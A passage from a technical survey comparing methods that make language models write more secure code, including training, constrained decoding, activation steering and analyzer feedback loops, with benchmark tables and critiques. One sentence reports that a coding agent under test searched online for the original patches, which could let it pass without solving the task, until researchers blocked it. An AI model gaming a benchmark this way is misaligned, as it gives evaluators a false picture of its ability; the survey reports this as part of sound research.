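| Qwen 14B-D | 29.6% | 32.9% | 37.1% | 55% | 49% |
| Llama 70B-D | 40.8% | 46.7% | 49.2% | 67% | 62% |

SecPI produced more programs that were both secure and correct on all four models, but fewer working programs overall. Out of every hundred programs from QwQ, about 27 fewer were working but vulnerable, 14 more were secure and correct, and 13 more were broken. This is a much better tradeoff than SVEN's, which broke more programs than it added secure and correct ones. Still, SecPI reduced function more than the paper's emphasis on preserved coding ability suggests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of general programming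 problems, QwQ fell from 59.4% to 52.6% and Qwen 14B-D from 52.0% to 45.0%, while the other two models improved by about two points.

On BaxBench, the secure-and-correct rate rose by 1.6 to 3.6 points, though Wang and colleagues advise caution about such small differences. They had to train the models on BaxBench's format first, because the models could hardly write a working server otherwise. The researchers also report gains on vulnerability classes absent from the training data.

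For QwQ on CWEval, the detailed prompt achieved most of SecPI's improvement without any training, reaching 60.7%. SecPI's practical advantage there is that nobody has to write the prompt.

In step 2, Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that named the exact vulnerability classes in each task. This prompt worked best for an untrained model, but a model trained on the resulting reasoning did much worse than one trained with the usual SecPI prompt. A model that is told a task involves path traversal doesn't have to work that out, so its reasoning skips a step that the trained model will need when the prompt doesn't name the class. The reasoning in the training data therefore has to include finding the flaw as well as repairing it.

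When the team replaced the security tasks with harmless exercises from the same collection and kept the security prompt, QwQ's secure-and-correct rate still rose to 55.8%. With contest problems, it fell to 45.9%. The team argues that practical exercises give the model something real to analyze, while the security concerns it raises about contest problems are mostly imaginary.

### SecureVibe: training agents with test results or hints

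A coding agent inspects a project, edits its files and runs commands over many steps. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents on tasks that both had solved with working code. The agent based on Qwen 3.5 35B was less than half as likely to plan and test for the tasks' hidden security risks as the more secure agent, which was based on GPT-5.6 Sol.

SecureVibe first fine-tunes the Qwen model on 1,648 examples of four kinds of work: writing code from a plain description, writing code with the vulnerability named, listing a task's unstated security requirements, and writing security tests. It then continues training in two alternative ways.

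The first experiment uses reinforcement learning with GRPO, with rewards based on functional and security tests. An agent that produces no code change gets the lowest reward, −1, so that submitting nothing is not the safest choice. A change that can't be applied gets −0.75, and one that fails both sets of tests gets −0.5. Working but vulnerable code gets 0.5, and code that passes everything gets 1. Training uses only groups of attempts in which the rewards differ and at least one is positive.

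The second is hint-guided self-distillation, in which one model plays both student and teacher. The student sees the plain task and writes a solution y. The teacher sees the same task with a hint, such as the vulnerability class or the likely attack, and computes what it would write next at each point in the student's text. Training moves the student toward the teacher:

L = Σ D( P(· | task, hint, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) , P(· | task, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

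D is a divergence like the one in SVEN's loss, and the sum runs over every token in the student's text. Suppose the student has written `send_` in the image function and gives `send_file` a probability of 70%. With a hint about path traversal, the same model might give it only 20%. Training then lowers the student's probability for `send_file`, even if none of its solutions has passed a security test.

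These hints name the vulnerability, and in SecPI naming it made the training data worse. The results may differ because SecPI copies whole passages of reasoning that assume the hint, whereas here the student writes the text without the hint and the teacher only adjusts its probabilities. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The next table shows results on tasks held out from training. AutoBaxBench tasks involve writing new web backends, and PatchEval-Gen tasks involve adding features to existing projects. Each cell gives the secure-and-correct rate, followed by pass@1 in brackets, both in percent.

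| Training | AutoBaxBench (420 tasks) | PatchEval-Gen (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 (33.7) | 13.3 (58.3) |
| Fine-tuning on the four kinds of work | 32.2 (47.7) | 12.7 (62.0) |
| Then reinforcement learning | 33.9 (51.0) | 14.0 (60.7) |
| Then hints | 32.9 (46.8) | 15.3 (60.0) |

Security and correctness clearly rose together on AutoBaxBench, and most of the gain came from fine-tuning. The secure-and-correct rate nearly doubled, partly because the model became better at writing servers. The share of working programs that were secure rose less, from 55% to 67% after reinforcement learning. On PatchEval-Gen, the best result was only two tasks better than the untrained model, and more than four in five of its original solutions were still broken or vulnerable.

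The gains carried over to BaxBench, where the secure-and-correct rate rose by up to 6.9 points and reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 32.9% to 41.1%. Wang and colleagues also report improvements on SusVibes, a benchmark built from existing repositories, including on classes absent from training. During those tests the agent often searched online for the original patches, which could have let it pass without solving the task, until the team blocked the searches. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests ordinary bug fixing, every trained version did better than the original model.

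Reinforcement learning worked better than hints on AutoBaxBench, while hints worked better on PatchEval-Gen, probably because the agent succeeded more often on AutoBaxBench during training. About 30% of its attempts there earned the full reward, compared with 15% on PatchEval-Gen. When secure solutions are rare, test results give the model little to learn from, while hints still provide a signal at every token. However, hints lowered pass@1 on both benchmarks compared with fine-tuning alone, by 0.9 and 2.0 points, which the team attributes to the model concentrating on security at the expense of the task.

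## Experiments that change decoding or internal activations

Constrained decoding limits which tokens the model can choose as it writes, so it can prevent an unsafe call without any training. In the version that Fu and colleagues published in 2024, a developer lists the strings that the program must contain and those it must not contain.

### Required and forbidden strings

A required string can be a function name such as `snprintf`, a type such as `uint64_t` or a file permission such as `0644`. Where one word is not enough, Fu and colleagues use a template. For an array access, the template is

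```c
if ({i} >= 0 && {i} < {size})
```

and they fill in the index and the size from the prompt. Of the 91 prompts in CodeGuard+, 42 call for a safe library function, 19 for a check on the user's input, and 12 for a way to keep the user's data separate from a command. The strings cover security only. Fu and colleagues left constraints on correctness to future work.

Their method, constrained beam sampling, extends several partial programs, or beams, in parallel. Take the image function, with `send_from_directory` required and `send_file` forbidden. Each step has four parts:

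1. For every beam, sample possible next tokens from the model's probabilities, leaving out any token that might lead to `send_file`.
2. Also extend the beams with the next token of `send_from_directory`, however low its probability.
3. Group all the candidates by how much of the required string they contain.
4. Keep the most probable candidates from each group, so that the number of beams stays the same.

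The groups are necessary because forced tokens are often improbable. If all beams were ranked together, those containing forced tokens could drop out before the required string was complete.

The table gives the secure-and-correct rate on CodeGuard+, followed by pass@1 in brackets, both in percent.

| Model | Beam sampling | Constrained beam sampling |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 33.77 (61.35) | 51.25 (61.05) |
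| CodeGen-2.7B with SVEN's prefix | 36.30 (55.24) | 46.26 (54.20) |
| StarCoder2-3B | 46.12 (77.62) | 59.56 (70.79) |
| CodeGemma-7B | 50.46 (78.41) | 59.34 (76.22) |
| Llama3-8B | 49.93 (82.20) | 58.48 (72.21) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 46.58 (80.65) | 57.97 (71.87) |
| CodeLlama-34B | 48.99 (81.65) | 60.85 (69.84) |

On CodeGen-2.7B, constrained decoding reached 51.25%, compared with 36.30% for prefix tuning. Pass@1 hardly changed, while the share of programs that worked but were vulnerable fell from 27.6% to 9.8%. Combining the two methods gave only 46.26%, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the prefix making the model produce less working code.

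The stronger models lost more working code. Out of every hundred programs from CodeLlama-34B, about 24 fewer worked but were vulnerable, 12 more were secure and correct, and 12 more failed the functional tests. Part of that loss may come from the scoring, because a prompt counts as zero on every measure if no program meets its constraints.

### Is the comparison with prefix tuning fair?

Fu and colleagues wrote the constraints by hand for each prompt, knowing which flaw it was likely to produce, so the constraints contain information that the prefix-tuned model never received. They say an undergraduate security course is enough preparation for writing them. But a developer who already knows that the image function needs `send_from_directory` has solved most of the security problem, and could type the call or ask for it. A fairer comparison would be against the unmodified model with the same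 advice in its prompt.

The two methods also had different numbers of attempts. For the prefix-tuned model, all ten programs per prompt counted. With constrained decoding, the researchers kept generating until ten programs met the constraints or they had generated 100. The 51.25% therefore describes only programs that passed a filter. Some of the gain might come from the filter alone, which anyone could apply to ordinary output with a text search.

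Meeting the constraints also did not guarantee security, because a program can put a required check in the wrong place or pass the wrong arguments to a safe function. About 84% of CodeGen's working programs were secure (51.25% ÷ 61.05%), and the analyzers flagged the rest.

Other groups have found smaller gains. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that constrained decoding raised the secure-and-correct rate on CWEval, which runs real attacks, from 13.6% to 15.9% for Llama3.1-8B and from 16.8% to 19.2% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite.

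### Judging a program before it is finished

Strings are a crude way to describe security, but richer rules are hard to apply to an unfinished program. If the model has written only the line that reads the image name from the web request, the next line may add the missing protection, so an analyzer cannot yet classify the program as secure or insecure. Forbidden strings avoid this problem because the decoder can block one before it is complete. A required string, however, can appear at any point before the end, so some attempts fail only once the program is finished.

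Fu and colleagues therefore also tried a method called MuCoLa, which revises the whole program at once. It represents every token of a full-length draft as a vector and repeatedly adjusts all the vectors to lower an energy:

E = −log P(program) + Σ λᵢ · (fᵢ − εᵢ) − Σ λⱼ · (fⱼ − εⱼ)

The first sum runs over required phrases and the second over forbidden ones. Each f is low when its phrase is present, ε is the level below which the phrase counts as present, and λ sets the weight of the constraint. The adjustments follow the gradient of E, with some random noise. A draft has low energy if the model assigns it high probability and it contains the required phrases but none of the forbidden ones.

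On StarCoder2-3B, the only model that could be used, MuCoLa's pass@1 was 46.07%, compared with 70.80% for ordinary sampling. Its secure-and-correct rate was 39.60%, barely above ordinary sampling's 38.88% and far below constrained beam sampling's 59.56%. MuCoLa had worked well on ordinary text, where a required phrase is typically one token and its position matters little. In code, required phrases are longer, a square bracket in place of a round one breaks the program, and a check for a null pointer is useless after the pointer has been used.

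Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, still recommends whole-program generation, using diffusion models, which produce and refine many parts of a program in parallel. Most security fixes take a line or two and stay within one function, so a generator could enforce rules such as "every array access has a bounds check" on each function or loop while generating it. Livshits wants hard rules because checkers based on language models can miss rare flaws that a persistent attacker will find. The paper has no experiments. MuCoLa's failure gives some reason for doubt, but only a limited one, because StarCoder2, unlike a diffusion model, was trained to write from left to right.

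### Co-decoding with a small security model

In co-decoding, a small security model, called the expert, suggests tokens while the main model writes, so a person doesn't have to name the right string. CoSec introduced this approach in 2024. Its successor, CoSec+, first trains the expert to imitate the main model and then trains it on secure code. Hu and colleagues built their method, CoGate, on CoSec+ in July 2026. The main model's weights don't change, but both models must divide text into the same tokens, so the expert comes from the same model family. The expert for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder has 1.5 billion parameters.

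At each step, the expert draws a token x. If B(x) is the main model's probability for x and S(x) is the expert's, CoSec accepts the token when

a < min(1, B(x) / S(x))

where a is normally 0.3. Otherwise the main model draws a token itself. Suppose the program has reached `send_`, and the main model gives the safe continuation `from` a probability of 0.2. If the expert gives it 0.5, the ratio is 0.4 and CoSec accepts it. If the expert gives it 0.8, the ratio is 0.25 and CoSec rejects it.

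The test blocks tokens that have a much lower probability under the main model than under the expert, which should help keep the code working. But it can also make the output less secure when the expert gives the safe token a higher probability. Suppose `file` is the only alternative to `from`. If the expert gives `from` a probability of 0.5, the program continues safely half the time. If the expert gives it 0.8, CoSec rejects every `from` that the expert suggests and leaves the choice to the main model, but accepts every `file`. The chance of a safe continuation is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, lower than the 20% for the main model alone.

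Hu and colleagues focus on the opposite case, where the expert is unsure. An expert that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would give each one 0.00002. CoSec would then accept any suggested token to which the main model gave more than 0.000006, even though the suggestion would be random and unrelated to security. CoGate therefore ignores the expert unless its confidence exceeds a threshold. One version measures confidence by the expert's highest probability, and another by entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. Both keep the original ratio test, so neither helps in the earlier example, where the expert is confident.

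To measure the effect of single suggestions, the team continued partial programs from StarCoder-7B 25 times each, with and without the expert's influence, and ran CWEval's tests on the results. The expert did more harm than good with the confidence threshold at 0.1. It helped most with the threshold between 0.5 and 0.7, and rarely intervened above 0.9.

The next table gives the secure-and-correct rate on CWEval for a single attempt, in percent.

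| Model | Base | CoSec+ | CoGate, highest probability | CoGate, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 7.9 | 9.8 | 13.7 | 10.9 |
| CodeGen-6.1B | 10.5 | 11.2 | 14.4 | 12.6 |
| StarCoder-1B | 8.1 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| StarCoder-7B | 10.9 | 12.7 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.2 | 11.0 | 12.2 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 13.6 | 16.4 | 16.6 | 19.8 |

On average, CoSec+ raised the rate from 10.0% to 11.9%, and the entropy version of CoGate raised it to 13.3%. Hu and colleagues' headline gain over CoSec+ is 12.6 points, on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, but it measures the chance that at least one of ten programs is good. For a single program from the same model, the rate was 16.4% with CoSec+, 16.6% with the highest-probability version of CoGate and 19.8% with the entropy version. CoSec+ also lowered HumanEval pass@1 by two to three points on three of the six models.

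### DeepGuard: reading several layers at once

The remaining methods work with the activations inside the main model. *DEEPGUARD* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise vulnerable code from each layer's activations. In four of five models, the signal was strongest at a middle layer and weaker at the last one. On the 32-layer Seed-Coder-8B, it peaked at layer 9. Most training methods use only the last layer's output, and Huang and colleagues argue that these methods therefore miss useful information.

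DeepGuard combines the activations of the last four layers and passes them to a small network, the security analyzer, which scores code from 0 to 1. The analyzer and the model, which DeepGuard fine-tunes with LoRA, train together on pairs of secure and vulnerable programs. The loss is

L = L_gen + w_sec · max(0, margin − (s_sec − s_vul)) + w_KL · L_KL

L_gen is the ordinary training loss on secure programs. The second term is zero once the secure program's score, s_sec, exceeds the vulnerable program's score, s_vul, by the margin. As in SVEN, the KL term keeps the model's probabilities close to the original model's.

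During training, DeepGuard also keeps a number T for every token in the vocabulary. T rises when the token appears in secure programs, falls when it appears in vulnerable ones, and stays between −1 and 1. When a prompt arrives, the analyzer gives it a score s, and DeepGuard adds a bias to each token's logit, the raw value from which the model computes its probability:

bias = (1 − s) · T / (largest absolute value of T)

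Suppose the prompt scores 0.4, and T is −1 for `file` and +1 for `from`. The biases are then −0.6 and +0.6, which change the split between `send_file` and `send_from_directory` from 70/30 to about 41/59.

The table compares DeepGuard with the unmodified model, CoSec and constrained decoding. Each cell gives the secure-and-correct rate, followed by pass@1 in brackets, both in percent.

| Model | Base | CoSec | Constrained decoding | DeepGuard |
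|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 69.6 (91.0) | 63.1 (82.1) | 71.2 (88.8) | 80.8 (86.7) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.9 (80.9) | 64.1 (80.8) | 70.3 (82.1) | 73.4 (83.2) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.0 (81.7) | 59.2 (81.8) | 76.5 (82.4) | 68.8 (81.1) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 68.8 (91.4) | 62.2 (84.2) | 75.8 (87.6) | 70.4 (88.5) |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 61.8 (84.9) | 62.8 (77.4) | 63.8 (77.1) | 80.7 (86.6) |

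DeepGuard gained 11.0 points on average and constrained decoding 7.7, while CoSec lost 1.5. Huang and colleagues write that DeepGuard's working programs were secure most often on all five models, but in their results constrained decoding did better on both DeepSeek-Coder models. The scores match whole numbers out of 1,700, which suggests the test used only 17 prompts, as few as the test of task vectors, with 100 programs for each. On Seed-Coder, a written instruction to produce safe code reached 74.5% on its own.

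Huang and colleagues removed parts of DeepGuard one at a time on Seed-Coder-8B:

| Version | pass@1 | secure@1_pass | Secure-and-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.59% | 93.21% | 80.71% |
| Without the KL term | 74.12% | 98.49% | 73.00% |
| Last layer only | 82.65% | 89.25% | 73.76% |
| Same bias strength for every prompt | 82.59% | 80.98% | 66.88% |
| Without the token bias | 84.76% | 72.52% | 61.47% |

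The results without the KL term show the trade-off between security and function. Almost every working program was secure, but pass@1 fell by more than 12 points. Out of every 100 programs, about 12 more were broken, 8 fewer were working and secure, and 5 fewer were working but vulnerable.

Without the token bias, a fixed list of favoured and disfavoured tokens, DeepGuard's secure-and-correct rate was 61.47%, about the same as the original model's 61.76%. Fine-tuning alone therefore did not raise the rate on this model, and the gain appeared only when the token bias was added. Testing the token bias on the original model would show whether fine-tuning is needed. The results also only partly support the explanation based on layers. Using four layers beat using one, but in four of the five models the probe's signal peaked before the last four layers, the only ones DeepGuard uses.

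A fixed list affects harmless code too. In one example, DeepGuard made the token `f` less likely because it can open a Python f-string, a common way to build an unsafe command, although most f-strings are harmless. On the three fine-tuned models that Huang and colleagues tested, adding the bias lowered HumanEval pass@1 by 5 to 7.5 points compared with the same models without it. The bias depends only on the prompt, so it can't adjust for a risk that appears later in the program. Recomputing it every 64 tokens made generation 39% slower, and recomputing it at every token made generation about 35 times slower.

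### SCS-Code: one vector for every task

SCS-Code, which Wendlinger and colleagues published in March 2026, needs no fine-tuning. They showed a model two Python programs labelled (A) and (B), one secure and one vulnerable, and asked it to choose. They then recorded the activations at one layer when the answer was the secure program and when it was the vulnerable one. The average difference over 50 pairs is the steering vector v. While the model writes code, SCS-Code adds the vector to that layer's activations a at every token:

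a ← a + α · v

Vectors from Python, C++ and Java code pointed in similar directions, so the team used the Python vector for every language. Setting α = 1 steers the model toward secure code, and α = −1 steers it away. The table gives results on CodeGuard+, with pass@1 in brackets.

| Model | α = −1 | Unmodified | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 31.6 (52.2) | 33.0 (52.9) | 34.9 (53.1) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 50.6 (76.4) | 49.7 (75.9) | 52.9 (78.8) |
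| Mistral-7B | 37.1 (73.0) | 44.2 (73.2) | 48.7 (76.5) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.3 (80.6) | 52.8 (80.3) | 60.3 (84.4) |
| CodeLlama-7B | 42.9 (66.2) | 42.1 (68.1) | 48.2 (65.7) |
| StarCoder2-7B | 42.2 (75.6) | 45.5 (73.0) | 46.4 (72.9) |

The secure-and-correct rate rose on all six models, by four points on average, and pass@1 fell noticeably only on CodeLlama. This is a good result for a method that uses 50 examples and one addition per token. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, because steering away from secure code also raised the secure-and-correct rate by almost a point on Llama3.1 and CodeLlama. Stronger steering does not solve this, because settings up to α = 3 on Llama3.1 raised the security rate but made the model write less working code.

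Constrained decoding alone did better than SCS-Code on CodeGuard+, with 59.2% on Llama3.1 and 62.4% on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Adding the steering vector raised these to 61.6% and 63.5%. On CWEval, SCS-Code did better, reaching 16.8% and 20.1% on the same two models, about one point more than constrained decoding. The CWEval comparison is probably more informative, because Fu and colleagues wrote their constraints for the prompts in CodeGuard+, and CWEval uses real attacks to determine whether code is secure.

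The team also tried a comment asking for secure code. On StarCoder2, it raised the security rate to 81.7% but cut pass@1 to 19.6%, often because the model then wrote only more comments.

### DuoSteer: separate vectors for security and correctness

A vector that steers a model toward secure code may also make the code less likely to work. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) therefore presents DuoSteer, which adds a second vector for correctness. DuoSteer works on attention heads, the parallel units within each layer that compute separate weighted averages of earlier text.

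Yan and Yao had Llama-3.1-8B write thousands of Python programs and matched them into 9,342 pairs of one secure and one vulnerable program, covering five vulnerability classes. To find which attention heads influence the model's preference for the secure program, they switched off one head at a time and measured how much that preference changed. A probe would have picked the wrong heads, because how well a head's activations revealed a vulnerability was almost uncorrelated with how much the head influenced the preference.

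For each class, the security vector v_sec is the average difference between secure and vulnerable programs at a head. The correctness vector v_cor comes from about 400 pairs in which both programs are secure but only one works. DuoSteer changes a head's output z as follows:

z ← z + α_s · v_sec / σ + α_c · v_cor / σ

Dividing by σ, the typical variation in the head's output, puts the two strengths on the same scale. Each vector is applied only at the heads that matter most for its purpose, and the two groups of heads overlap only partly.

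CodeQL checked security, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each program worked. Yan and Yao multiply the share of secure programs by the share of correct ones to get a joint score. This product equals the true share of programs that are both secure and correct only if security and correctness are independent. The two shares still limit what the true share can be. If 45.1% of programs are secure and 90.2% are correct, between 35.3% and 45.1% must be both. The last column shows the ranges calculated this way.

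| Class | Vulnerable | Correct | Possible secure-and-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% → 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% | 40.0–67.1% → 31.4–61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% → 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% | 35.3–45.1% → 78.4–82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% | 0–25.5% → 0–27.5% |
| Certificate checks | 5.9% → 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% | 35.3–41.2% → 53.0–60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7% → 0% | 58.8% → 94.1% | 0–35.3% → 94.1% |

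For three classes, the ranges before and after do not overlap, so by these measurements the secure-and-correct rate must have risen. The correctness vector accounts for much of the improvement. On unsafe deserialization, where a program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker may control, 19.6% of programs were still vulnerable with the security vector alone, and only 54.9% were correct.

Unit tests were available for three of the classes. They confirmed the gain on deserialization, where the share of working programs rose from 62.7% to 88.2%, and the loss on cross-site scripting, where it fell from 86.3% to 78.4%.

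DuoSteer's joint score of 94.1% on deserialization comes from the main experiment, in which the model always took the most likely token. When Yan and Yao instead sampled at a temperature of 0.7, the score fell to 39.6%, still well above the unsteered model's 9.7%. They had also chosen the steering strengths on the test tasks, which numbered 51 for most classes. Choosing the strengths on separate data made no difference on deserialization, but it reduced the gain in the joint score on code injection from 4.7 points to 0.9.

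DuoSteer did not help Llama with path traversal, the flaw in the image function, possibly because most of the path traversal training pairs had no single identifiable kind of fix. Secure versions of deserialization code, by contrast, usually replace one dangerous call with a safe one, so the average difference between secure and vulnerable programs has a clear meaning. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DuoSteer raised the joint score on all five classes, including path traversal, though several of these gains were within the margin of error.

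Like constrained decoding, DuoSteer requires someone to know which class of vulnerability a task is likely to lead to before the model starts writing, because its vectors, heads and strengths differ for each class. SCS-Code avoids this by using one vector for all classes, but its gains are smaller.

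## Experiments with analyzer and test feedback during generation

An analyzer loop doesn't need anyone to predict the vulnerability, because it waits for a draft and lets a tool find the flaw.

### The basic analyzer loop

In the basic version, the model gets its draft back with the analyzer's alerts and revises it until no alerts remain or it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, ran such a loop with GPT-4o on PythonSecurityEval, a set of 470 Python tasks from Stack Overflow. One task involves counting the rows in a database table. GPT-4o's first version put the table's name straight into the query:

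```python
query = f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}"
cursor.execute(query)
```

Bandit warned of possible SQL injection. The next prompt showed the warning beside this line, and GPT-4o replaced the query with a placeholder:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

Blyth and colleagues present the warning as resolved, but the database rejects this query because a placeholder can only stand for a value, and a table name is part of the command itself. The function catches the error, prints a message and returns nothing.

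Tests can catch such repairs. In this loop, a version that passes its functional tests gets a score based on the number and severity of its remaining alerts, and a version that fails gets the worst possible score. A new version replaces the old one only if it scores at least as well. Over ten rounds, the share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from about 44% to between 13% and 15%, and the share that passed their tests rose from about 37% to 47%. The tests probably contributed more than the analyzer to the higher pass rate, because the loop also showed GPT-4o the errors from failed tests, and the same tests determined the final pass rate.

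More than half of the final programs still failed. When both versions of a program failed, the loop kept the one with fewer alerts, so it could keep a repair like the placeholder query. About 5% of the rounds also added a security flaw.

### FDSP: several candidate fixes

An alert names a problem and a line but doesn't explain how to fix it. Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?*, added a step in which the model reads Bandit's report and proposes several fixes. Their method is called Feedback-Driven Security Patching, or FDSP. For the row-counting task, GPT-4 proposed three:

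- use placeholders in the query
- check the table's name against a list of approved names, because placeholders don't work for table names
- use a library that builds the query

The model then tries to apply each fix, several times if necessary, and FDSP returns the first program in which Bandit finds no security issues. Having several fixes helps when the first is wrong, as it is here. Bandit flagged 10.0% of GPT-4's final programs when the model proposed only one fix per program, compared with 7.4% for the full method.

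The next table shows the share of GPT-4's programs that each analyzer flagged on PythonSecurityEval. GPT-4 is an old model, but the gap between the two columns is still instructive.

| What GPT-4 received after its first draft | Flagged by Bandit | Flagged by CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.2% | 17.9% |
| A request to fix any security issue | 25.1% | 9.6% |
| Its own feedback on the draft | 24.8% | 8.7% |
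| Bandit's report | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| Bandit's report, explained in plain language | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Candidate fixes (FDSP) | 7.4% | 7.7% |

By Bandit's count, FDSP looks far better than simply asking GPT-4 to fix any security issue. By the count of CodeQL, which played no part in the loop, FDSP's advantage is only 1.9 percentage points. On the study's two other prompt sets, the simple request did better by CodeQL's count, with 4.7% flagged versus 6.7% for FDSP on one and 5.8% versus 8.3% on the other. The abstract of the journal version, *Leveraging Static Analysis for Feedback-Driven Security Patching in LLM-Generated Code* (Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues, 2025), reports a reduction of up to 33% with Bandit and 12% with CodeQL.

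Alrashedy and colleagues also examined seven programs that FDSP had failed to repair. In each case, FDSP had proposed a valid fix, but GPT-4 failed to apply it. They ran no functional tests and acknowledge that a repair may break the program.

### PromSec: a repaired graph and a rewritten prompt

PromSec changes the prompt instead of asking for a repair. As Nazzal and Khreishah (2024), in *PromSec*, describe it, each round has five steps:

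1. The model writes a program, and Bandit counts the flaws. If there are none, the process stops.
2. PromSec converts the program into a graph, usually one that shows the order in which its parts can run.
3. A neural network changes the graph to remove flaws.
4. PromSec turns the new graph back into code.
5. The language model reads this code and writes a detailed prompt that could have produced it. That prompt starts the next round.

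The goal is a prompt whose program c makes the following sum as small as possible:

α · k(c) + β · d(c, c₀)

Here k(c) is the number of flaws and d(c, c₀) measures how far the program's function departs from that of the first draft c₀. The words of a prompt can't be adjusted by gradient descent on an analyzer's count, so PromSec trains the graph network instead. One part of the training loss rewards graphs that a second network can't distinguish from those of real programs. The other part is contrastive:

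L = −log [ exp(gᵢ) / (exp(gᵢ) + Σ exp(gᵢⱼ)) ]

gᵢ = α · (flaws removed from program i) + β · (similarity of its old and new graphs)

The sum runs over the other training programs j, and gᵢⱼ is the same score for program i compared with program j. The minus sign in each exponent of the published formula is presumably a misprint, because it would reward the opposite behaviour.

Nazzal and Khreishah set both weights to 1. If similarity runs from 0 to 1, removing one more flaw counts at least as much as preserving the program's entire structure. The loss therefore does little to stop the network from deleting the vulnerable part. In an experiment without the language model, the graph network still removed the flaws, but the programs became less similar to the originals.

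The complete PromSec method removed most of the flaws in 100 test programs within 20 rounds, using about 14 model calls per program. Repeatedly applying hand-written repair prompts took 127 calls and left more flaws. Bandit both guided the process and counted the remaining flaws. To check whether the programs still functioned the same way, Nazzal and Khreishah mainly compared graphs, but they also ran 20 purpose-built programs on 1,000 random inputs each. All 20 gave the same outputs after PromSec, compared with 5 after the repeated repair prompts. They also report some success on vulnerability classes withheld from training.

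### Giving the alert while the model writes

In a November 2026 study, Lunghi and colleagues tested FDSP, PromSec and two new methods that intervene before the program is finished, measuring security and function separately. After each line the model completes, the new methods run Semgrep on the partial program if it parses. Semgrep can apply rules that match a short pattern, such as a call to `eval`, without seeing the whole program. If it raises an alert, the methods stop the model, delete the flagged code and everything after it, and pass on the alert in one of two ways.

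**Comment** puts the alert in a code comment. The model is instructed to begin each block with a comment about what it will do next. After an alert, the software goes back to the last such comment before the flagged line and adds a second one, which quotes Semgrep's message and states that the model will avoid the issue. The model then continues from there.

**Steering** adds the alert and a recommended fix to the end of the user's prompt, with an instruction to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task. GPT-5.2 wrote one recommendation for each Semgrep rule before the experiments began. If the same alert comes back, the model starts writing the program again from the beginning, because the cause may be an earlier decision, such as which library to import. After five rollbacks, the model finishes the program with the analyzer switched off.

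The study also included Self-Refine, in which the model critiques and revises its own program until it finds no more problems. Self-Refine uses no analyzer, so it shows how much revision alone helps.

For FDSP, Lunghi and colleagues discarded any candidate that didn't parse, since an analyzer reports no issues in such code. They had to train PromSec's graph network themselves because the published release didn't include a trained one, so their PromSec results may differ from the original's.

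The three models were Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The table gives DeepSeek's secure-and-correct rate on three benchmarks and, in brackets, the share of its programs that worked, both in percent. The last column gives the number of output tokens on RiskyPy relative to ordinary generation, including tokens that a rollback discarded.

| Method | RiskyPy | SecEvalPlus | BaxBench | Tokens on RiskyPy |
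|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 (96.3) | 31.4 (82.6) | 38.9 (65.9) | 1.0× |
| Self-Refine | 63.5 (89.5) | 31.2 (81.9) | 37.7 (65.1) | 18.3× |
| FDSP | 66.2 (77.6) | 31.2 (81.4) | 2.4 (2.4) | 9.8× |
| PromSec | 44.7 (77.6) | 29.3 (81.0) | 38.1 (61.9) | 24.1× |
| Comment | 45.7 (81.3) | 34.3 (81.9) | 38.9 (68.3) | 1.9× |
| Steering | 64.4 (82.2) | 34.8 (81.7) | 28.6 (48.0) | 1.7× |

On RiskyPy, Steering raised the secure-and-correct rate from 52.5% to 64.4%, close to FDSP's result, while using less than a fifth of the tokens. Per hundred programs, Steering produced 12 more that were secure and correct, 26 fewer that worked but were vulnerable, and 14 more that were broken. Self-Refine added 11 secure and correct programs without an analyzer and broke only 7. The gains from Steering, FDSP and Self-Refine were all statistically significant, but much of the benefit may come from having a capable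 model review its code again. Lunghi and colleagues didn't test a prompt that simply asks for secure code, a control that would have needed even less computation.

Comment uses the same analyzer as Steering but lowered the rate on RiskyPy only to 45.7%. Steering's advantage may come from GPT-5.2's recommendations, which it supplies in addition to the analyzer's feedback.

Steering uses fewer tokens than FDSP but takes longer. DeepSeek normally took two seconds per RiskyPy program. Steering was 9.6 times slower because it ran Semgrep after every line and restarted the request, while FDSP was 8.0 times slower. With as many tokens as FDSP uses, a developer could instead generate about ten independent drafts and pick the best, but this study didn't try that.

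Neither Qwen model gained significantly from any method on any benchmark. On RiskyPy, Steering lowered the secure-and-correct rate from 31.5% to 28.8% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 34.7% to 30.6% for the larger one. It did make both models' code more secure on average. For the larger model, the share of programs the judge rated secure rose from 42.0% to 56.6%, but the share that worked fell from 82.6% to 62.6%. With PromSec, the smaller model produced working code on only 1.4% of the tasks. The Qwen2.5 models date from 2024 and differ from DeepSeek in age, size and training, so it is unclear from this study which difference matters.

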